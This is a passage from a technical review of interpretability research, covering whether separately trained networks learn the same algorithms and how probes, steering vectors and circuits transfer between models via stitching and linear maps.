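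The researchers relabelled the inputs, as in the example of networks A and B, to compare units with different frequencies. After relabelling, first-layer units from Clock networks, Pizza networks and ordinary feed-forward networks looked much the same. In feed-forward networks with up to four layers, the researchers could usually replace the units with fitted sine waves without reducing accuracy. Later layers of transformers required more complicated waves.

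This doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues, because the two claims concern different levels of detail. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that Clocks and Pizzas may be different implementations of their algorithm. The abstract description covers more networks but predicts less about each one. For instance, it doesn't predict that a Pizza network with a single circle will fail on opposite numbers.

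In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that even the implementations are nearly the same. Their argument concerns the phases $\varphi_i$ and $\psi_i$ of the first-layer units. If the two phases are equal in every unit, all units with the same frequency depend on two quantities, $\cos wa+\cos wb$ and $\sin wa+\sin wb$. Plotted together, these fill a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. If the phases are independent, the units depend on four quantities, which form a torus, the surface of a ring.

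Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in both of the architectures that Zhong and colleagues had compared, including the original Clock network. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases of the two architectures had very similar distributions. Only feed-forward networks that received the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ separately formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They consider the universality hypothesis viable again because the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

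In the ReLU formula, if the phases are independent, the average over many units gives the Clock's score, $\cos w(a+b-c)$, even without attention. If the phases are equal, the average gives exactly the Pizza's score, including the factor that depends on $a-b$. So you can't tell from a network's scores whether it multiplies in its attention layer, as the Clock is supposed to.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed, across several learning rules. This is strong evidence against the Pizza, but it fits either a Clock or a torus. The paper also shows that a good fit can mislead, because the formulas for each algorithm explain 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by the other.

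### Language models trained separately

Nobody has worked out a whole language model in this detail, so researchers compare parts of models. *Position* (2026) points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it also exists in a copy trained with another random seed.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) makes this comparison for GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their seed. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. For each model, the study tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 attention heads with the most influence on the task. By the same criterion, some models needed two heads and others needed three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. The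 circuits therefore aren't identical, but a difference of one head doesn't show that the models use different algorithms, since two heads in one model could together do what a single head does in another.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each small model, with two to eight layers, and five copies of each model the size of GPT-2 small. For each attention head, they recorded how much each token attended to every other token in 100 prompts, and found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the output.

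Some of this pattern may come from the method, because heads within the early and late layers also resembled one another more, which makes a good match easier to find there. Still, a typical middle-layer head often had no close counterpart, and there was weak evidence that heads without one matter more in later layers. Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that handles weight decay separately, made heads clearly more reproducible in the deeper models and hardly changed the models' performance. The extent to which circuits recur may therefore depend on training choices that have little effect on performance.

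Simple circuits seem to recur more reliably than complicated ones. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three language models with about a billion parameters each. Within the first 2% of training, all three developed attention heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue repeated sequences. But their circuits for tasks that combine several skills differed. The models had different architectures, so the random seed can't account for all of the difference.

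The strongest evidence for shared circuits comes from vision models. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* trains one set of sparse features to describe two models at once. A few hundred features that appeared in both models' circuits were typically enough to retain 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Describing both models with one set of features may itself encourage overlap, so a useful control would be to apply the method to models known to work differently.

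Language models also represent numbers with periodic features like those learned by networks trained on modular addition. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds that models from different families use the same dominant frequencies, whereas small networks trained on modular addition often learn different ones. A likely reason for the difference is that the numbers can be relabelled in ways that leave addition modulo a prime unchanged, so all frequencies are equally useful. Numbers in ordinary text don't have this symmetry, because people write them in base ten and use round numbers more often.

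Learning the same frequencies doesn't necessarily mean learning the same algorithm, though. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that transformers and linear recurrent networks learned the same frequencies, but that a number's remainder was easier to read from some models' activations than from others'.

### The level at which networks agree

For modular addition, the answer to whether separate networks learn the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes.

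| Level of description | Do separately trained networks agree? | Can permutation alignment test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: combine partial information from several frequencies | Yes, in nearly all networks that researchers have worked out | No |
| Procedure: Clock, Pizza or torus | Depends on the architecture, and researchers dispute the details | Only if the networks share frequencies |
| Components: which frequencies | Often not | Yes |
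| Units: which phases | Not exactly, but wide layers contain close matches if the frequency is the same | Yes |

If A and B both used frequency 1 and had wide hidden layers, most units in A would have a partner in B with nearly the same phases, and the matched-unit correlation would be high. So alignment can show whether two runs learned the same components. This tests strong universality, while the evidence from small networks mostly supports the weak form.

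If every unit had an almost perfect counterpart and the weights between units also matched, the two networks would run the same algorithm step by step. Typical matched-unit correlations of about 0.4 are far too low to support this conclusion. They don't show that the networks work differently either, since even the near-zero correlations between A and B don't show that.

To detect whether two networks share the same general plan, researchers would need a comparison that also allows for relabelled inputs and outputs. We can list every relabelling that preserves the task for modular addition, but no such list exists for language. Researchers would probably have to work out both language networks' algorithms before they could tell whether they were the same.

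## Can an interpretability finding be carried from one network to another?

A finding about one network can be useful in a second network even if nobody knows whether the two networks run the same algorithm. For example, if researchers have found the direction that represents sentiment in one language model, they can translate it into a second model's activation space and check whether it tracks sentiment there too. The right translation depends on the kind of finding.

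Probes and steering vectors are two kinds of interpretability finding. A probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts whether an input has some property. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more positive.

| Finding in network A | Map it needs | Test in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Label of a unit | A permutation, or the unit's best match | The matched unit responds to the same new inputs, and switching it off has the same effect |
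| Probe | A linear map from B's activations to A's | It separates labelled examples about as well as a probe trained on B |
| Steering vector | A linear map from A's activations to B's | It changes behaviour as much as B's own vector, with the same side effects |
| Sparse autoencoder | Both linear maps | It reconstructs B's activations, and its features are active on the same inputs as in A |
| Circuit | Matching maps in every layer involved, such as one permutation per layer | Disabling the corresponding parts changes B's behaviour in the same way |

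### Why probes and steering vectors need different maps

Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the two networks' activations on the same input, and suppose that $h_B\approx Mh_A+c$. A steering vector $v$ is a difference between two activations, so the constant $c$ cancels and the vector becomes $Mv$ in B. A probe $w$ turns an activation into a score. To use it on B, we translate B's activations back with a second map, $h_A\approx Nh_B+c'$, which gives

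$$w^\top h_A\approx (N^\top w)^\top h_B+w^\top c'.$$

The probe therefore becomes $N^\top w$.

For example, let A's activations be $(x_1,x_2)$ and B's be $(2x_1,x_2)$. The probe (1, 1) computes $x_1+x_2$ in A, and the probe (½, 1) computes the same sum in B. But the steering vector (1, 1), which raises both activations by 1 in A, becomes (2, 1) in B. If we used (2, 1) as the probe in B, it would compute $4x_1+x_2$.

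The two rules agree when the map is a rotation or a permutation, because the inverse of either is its transpose. No rotation exists between models of different widths, so researchers usually fit two general linear maps. Transferring a sparse autoencoder requires both maps, since its encoder works like a set of probes and its decoder like a set of steering vectors.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general way to compare networks:

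1. Train A and B separately, then freeze all their weights.
2. Cut both at layer $\ell$, keeping A's lower layers and B's upper layers.
3. Put a small trainable layer $s$ between them. In a convolutional network, it replaces each channel with a weighted sum of the channels at the same position in the image.
4. Train only this layer, using the task's labels.
5. Compare the stitched network with B. The difference is the stitching penalty,

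$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal L\big(B_{>\ell}\circ s\circ A_{\le\ell}\big)-\mathcal L(B).$$

The test ignores any difference between the layers that an allowed map can undo. If $s$ can only be a permutation, the test measures whether the units match. Bansal and colleagues mostly allowed any linear map, so their results are evidence about whether two layers contain the same usable information, not about whether they have the same units.

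Lenc and Vedaldi joined the lower layers of several networks to the upper layers of AlexNet. Without a map between the two parts, the error on ImageNet exceeded 99%. With a trained map after the first convolutional layer, the error was 43%, the same as for the unmodified AlexNet. With the map after the fifth layer, the error was 50% when the lower layers came from another network trained on ImageNet and 65% when they came from a network trained to recognize places.

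Bansal and colleagues found that ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations could be stitched together at any layer with an accuracy loss of at most about three percentage points. CKA between such networks varied and could be close to zero. The two measures differ partly because stitching can ignore irrelevant activity. Appending 1,000 random numbers to a layer's activations lowers their CKA with the original activations, but the stitching layer can give the added numbers zero weight.

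A powerful enough stitching layer could learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network for the lower layers. The stitching penalty was high, especially when they cut the networks near the output, so a linear map can't make up for untrained lower layers.

### Stitching networks that use different information

That control doesn't rule out successful stitching between networks that use different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) demonstrated this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* with colored versions of MNIST. They trained one network to recognize digits whatever the background color, and another to recognize plain patches of color. They stitched the color network's lower layers into a network trained on grey digits, and trained the stitching layer to map each color to one of the ten digit classes. At every layer, the stitched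 network classified 100% of the color patches correctly, compared with 99% accuracy for the digit network on its own task. The patches contained no shapes, so the two networks can't have been using the same information.

Smith and colleagues also replaced the lower layers with artificial activations, made by choosing a random point for each class and adding noise to it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet when it received these activations. The last column is for an ImageNet network's lower layers stitched into a network that recognizes birdsong, and tested on ten classes of photographs.

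| Position of the stitch | Random clusters into ImageNet network | ImageNet network into birdsong network |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| Before block 2 | 4.1 | 19.0 |
| Before block 3 | 96.6 | 25.0 |
| Before block 4 | 100 | 46.2 |
| Before block 5 | 100 | 75.6 |
| Before the final layer | 100 | 88.4 |
| Upper network on its own task | 76.1 | 78.0 |

Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching works here because the activations already form well-separated clusters, one for each of the ten classes. The stitching layer only has to send each cluster to a place that the upper layers classify correctly. A linear map plus a constant can send ten cluster centers to any ten targets, unless one center is a weighted average of the others with weights that sum to 1 (some possibly negative). An untrained network doesn't separate the classes this well, which is why it failed Bansal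 and colleagues' control.

The objection is strongest for stitches near the output, where any accurate classifier has separated its classes. Low penalties in early layers are better evidence of shared features, but the color network also had low penalties there, since color is easy to separate from the start. A failed stitch doesn't prove that the features differ, because training may have failed to find a good map.

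Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until A's lower layers respond almost as they do to the original image. They then train the stitching layer on these artificial images to reproduce B's responses to them. If A uses only color and B uses the digit, an artificial image may have the right color but no recognizable digit. B will then respond differently to it than to the original, and the stitching layer will learn a poor map. On image classifiers, this test separated networks that relied on different cues but looked alike under ordinary stitching.

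Another precaution is to fit the map without using the task's labels. Most of the recent work on language models does this.

### Transfers between language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a linear map in each direction between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They trained the two maps together to predict each model's activations from the other's and to invert each other.

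The stitched Gemma-2 models worked, but less well than either original. When the lower layers of Gemma-2 2B fed the upper layers of Gemma-2 9B, the loss on ordinary text was 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the larger model alone and 2.52 for the smaller one. Stitching in the other direction gave a loss of 2.73. For GPT-2, going from the small model to the medium one gave a loss of 3.08, almost exactly that of the small model alone.

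How well a finding transferred depended on its type:

- Sparse autoencoders transferred poorly without further training. From Gemma-2 2B to 9B, they left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. The smaller model's residual stream has fewer dimensions, so a carried autoencoder can detect features in only part of the larger model's. As a starting point for training a new autoencoder on Pythia-160M, however, a carried one saved 30% to 50% of the computation.
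- Probes did better. A probe trained on Pythia-70M's activations was about as accurate on Pythia-160M, without retraining, as one trained there directly, on average over eight datasets.
- Steering vectors for the language of the response gave mixed results. For some languages they worked about as well as the second model's own vectors, and for others they hardly worked at all. More common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions did worse.

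The function of a single feature can also change between networks. Chen and colleagues found an autoencoder feature in GPT-2 small that switches off an attention head. In GPT-2 medium, the feature did the same but also activated attention, which they describe as somewhat mysterious. They would have missed this second function if they had tested only for the first.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from different model families. They fitted maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts, without labels for the concepts they wanted to carry, so the maps couldn't simply match one set of labelled clusters to another. They then carried probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between all three models.

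The probes' score is AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so chance is 0.5. Across all 12 combinations of concept, source model and target model, the carried probe kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance that the target model's own probe had. Carried steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and in 11 of the 12 combinations they kept a smaller share than the probe did.

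A probe that keeps 85% of its advantage over chance can still make many more mistakes. The models' own probes had AUROCs of about 0.97, so when given a positive and a negative example, they ranked the two wrongly about 3% of the time. Keeping 85% of the advantage lowers the AUROC to about 0.90 and raises the error rate to about 10%.

The difference between probes and steering vectors is less certain than the count of 11 out of 12 suggests. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. AUROC also compresses differences near its maximum, and probes did better in only nine cases on a scale that avoids this. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than the models. But even within one model, a successful probe doesn't guarantee that steering along it will work.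 Steering along the best probe for truthfulness changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, at the same level of side effects.

Other studies support this result. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a map between two models using only the vectors they use to score possible next tokens. Most of the steering vectors this map carries between Llama 3 models of different sizes have effects similar to the originals. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on one set of concepts and tests it by steering with other concepts. As a control, it also fits a rotation to wrongly paired concepts. If this rotation worked as well as the real one, the transfer wouldn't depend on matching concepts.

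### Carrying a pruning mask

A circuit is harder to carry from one network to another than a direction, because its connections have to match as well as its features. Pruning provides some indirect evidence that connections can match. A pruning mask lists which of a network's weights to keep and which to set to zero. To find a good mask, researchers typically train a network, remove the smallest 20% of its weights, return the rest to their values from early in training, train again, and repeat the process many times.

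*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* applied this procedure separately to two VGG-16s trained on CIFAR-10. The permutation that aligned the two full networks also aligned their pruned versions at each stage of pruning. It gave lower barriers than matching the pruned networks directly, so at least some of the direct method's failures occurred because its search missed a better permutation.

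The study then permuted A's masks and used them on B. If a mask keeps the connection between two units in A, the permuted mask keeps the connection between their partners in B. After retraining, B was as accurate as the full network, even with a mask that kept only 6.8% of the weights. Without the permutation, A's masks failed at every level of pruning. The permuted and unpermuted masks keep the same number of weights in each layer, so the difference depends on which connections they keep.

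Weight matching tends to line up A's large weights with B's, so a carried mask may partly just pick out B's large weights. That can't be the full explanation, because removing B's smallest weights in one step stopped working at a milder level of pruning than the carried mask did. Evidently, some of the same connections are useful in both networks. But B was retrained after pruning, so this doesn't show that those connections perform the same computation in both. To show that a circuit carries over, researchers would have to disable its counterpart in B without retraining and see whether the same behaviour disappears.

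### Giving units fixed identities

Researchers could avoid the matching problem if the same feature always ended up in the same unit. Freezing shared early layers moves networks some way towards this, as Brown and colleagues found. Bürgin and colleagues study a more direct approach, in which every training run uses the same built-in differences between units. A layer's weights are

$$W_{\text{eff}}=F+D\odot W,$$

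where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $F$ and $D$ are fixed parts of the design, the same in every run, and only $W$ is trained. Setting an entry of $D$ to zero, for instance, prevents training from changing that weight.

The theory relies on realization cost, the size of the smallest trainable weights that let a given unit compute a given function on the inputs that occur. Suppose two units have fixed weights (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the layer needs one unit with total weights (3, 1) and another with (1, 3). If the first unit takes (3, 1) and the second takes (1, 3), their trainable weights are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the squares sum to 2. If the units swap functions, their trainable weights are (−2, 3) and (3, −2), and the squares sum to 26. Weight decay favours small weights, so training should arrive at the arrangement with the smaller sum whatever the seed.

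Giving units different fixed weights removes the formal symmetry, since swapping two units now changes the network. But how easily one unit can learn the other's function still depends on the data. If the two inputs in the example are always equal, only the sum of a unit's weights matters. Both units start with a sum of 3, so any given function is equally easy for either unit to learn, and separate runs may assign the functions differently.

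Bürgin and colleagues prove that swaps are expensive when the fixed weights are large compared with the trained ones and the inputs vary in enough directions. If the inputs vary in $k$ directions and the layer has $m$ units, the smallest gap between two units' fixed parts, as seen by the data, is at least on the order of

$$\sigma_F\sqrt k\,m^{-2/k},$$

where $\sigma_F$ is the size of the fixed weights. For 64 units, this is roughly 200 times larger with 32 directions than with 2. In experiments with that many units, averaging two networks without alignment cost 46.4 points of accuracy with 2 directions and 6.1 points with 32.

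Fixing some weights at zero is usually not enough to remove the need for alignment. Networks with only this change had high barriers without alignment, and permutation lowered the barriers about as much as in ordinary networks. Missing connections have little effect when a unit can get the same information from other inputs, such as neighbouring pixels. They can be enough if each direction of variation in the data depends on only a few inputs.

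Large fixed weights did work on MNIST, where the networks merged without alignment and the best permutation matched units hardly better than leaving them in place. ResNets on CIFAR-10 improved too, but less. However, large fixed weights limit what a network can learn. For networks with one hidden layer, Bürgin and colleagues prove that some functions become hard to approximate when training can move the weights only slightly from their fixed values. Someone who wants stable unit labels may therefore have to accept a less capable network.

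### What an auditor can assume about a retrained model

Suppose an auditor has studied a model and the developer then retrains it from a new random seed. The old unit numbers can't be used to locate the same features in the new model unless the design fixes the units' identities. The auditor can reasonably expect a broad concept such as sentiment to still have a direction that can be found with a linear map, but the evidence comes from only a few concepts, so each finding needs its own test.

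That test should use labelled examples that were not used to fit the map. It should also compare the carried finding with one made directly in the new model, and with one carried by a map fitted to wrongly paired data. A probe that passes still needs a new threshold, because AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks examples. Steering strengths also need to be reset. Sadeghi and Becker used one-tenth the strength for Gemma that they used for the other two models, because Gemma's activations were so much larger.

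Some labels also have to be collected again for the new model. Sadeghi and Becker transferred a probe that detects questions a model can't answer, and it kept 89% to 96% of the advantage over chance achieved by a probe trained on the target model. But the overlap between the models' unanswerable questions was only moderate, so if an auditor reused the first model's labels to test the second, some of the labels would be wrong.

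If the developer has only fine-tuned the model, the units probably remain in place, and the auditor may not need a map. The findings can still be out of date. *Represented but misread* (2026) combined layers from language models before and after fine-tuning, with no map between them, and the combined models still produced fluent text. On a test of authorship, the original Apertus model scored 0.43, where zero is chance. It scored −0.50 when its first 8 of 32 layers were replaced by the fine-tuned ones. The paper argues that fine-tuning changes how models read out information they still represent, so a probe can keep working after the behaviour it was meant to predict has changed.

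Findings that a model lacks a feature transfer least well. A probe or autoencoder carried over from one model to another is built to detect only what the first model represented. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations on neutral text, and anything new in the target could lie in the unexplained variance. An auditor who found no sign of deception in the first model would have to search the second one directly.
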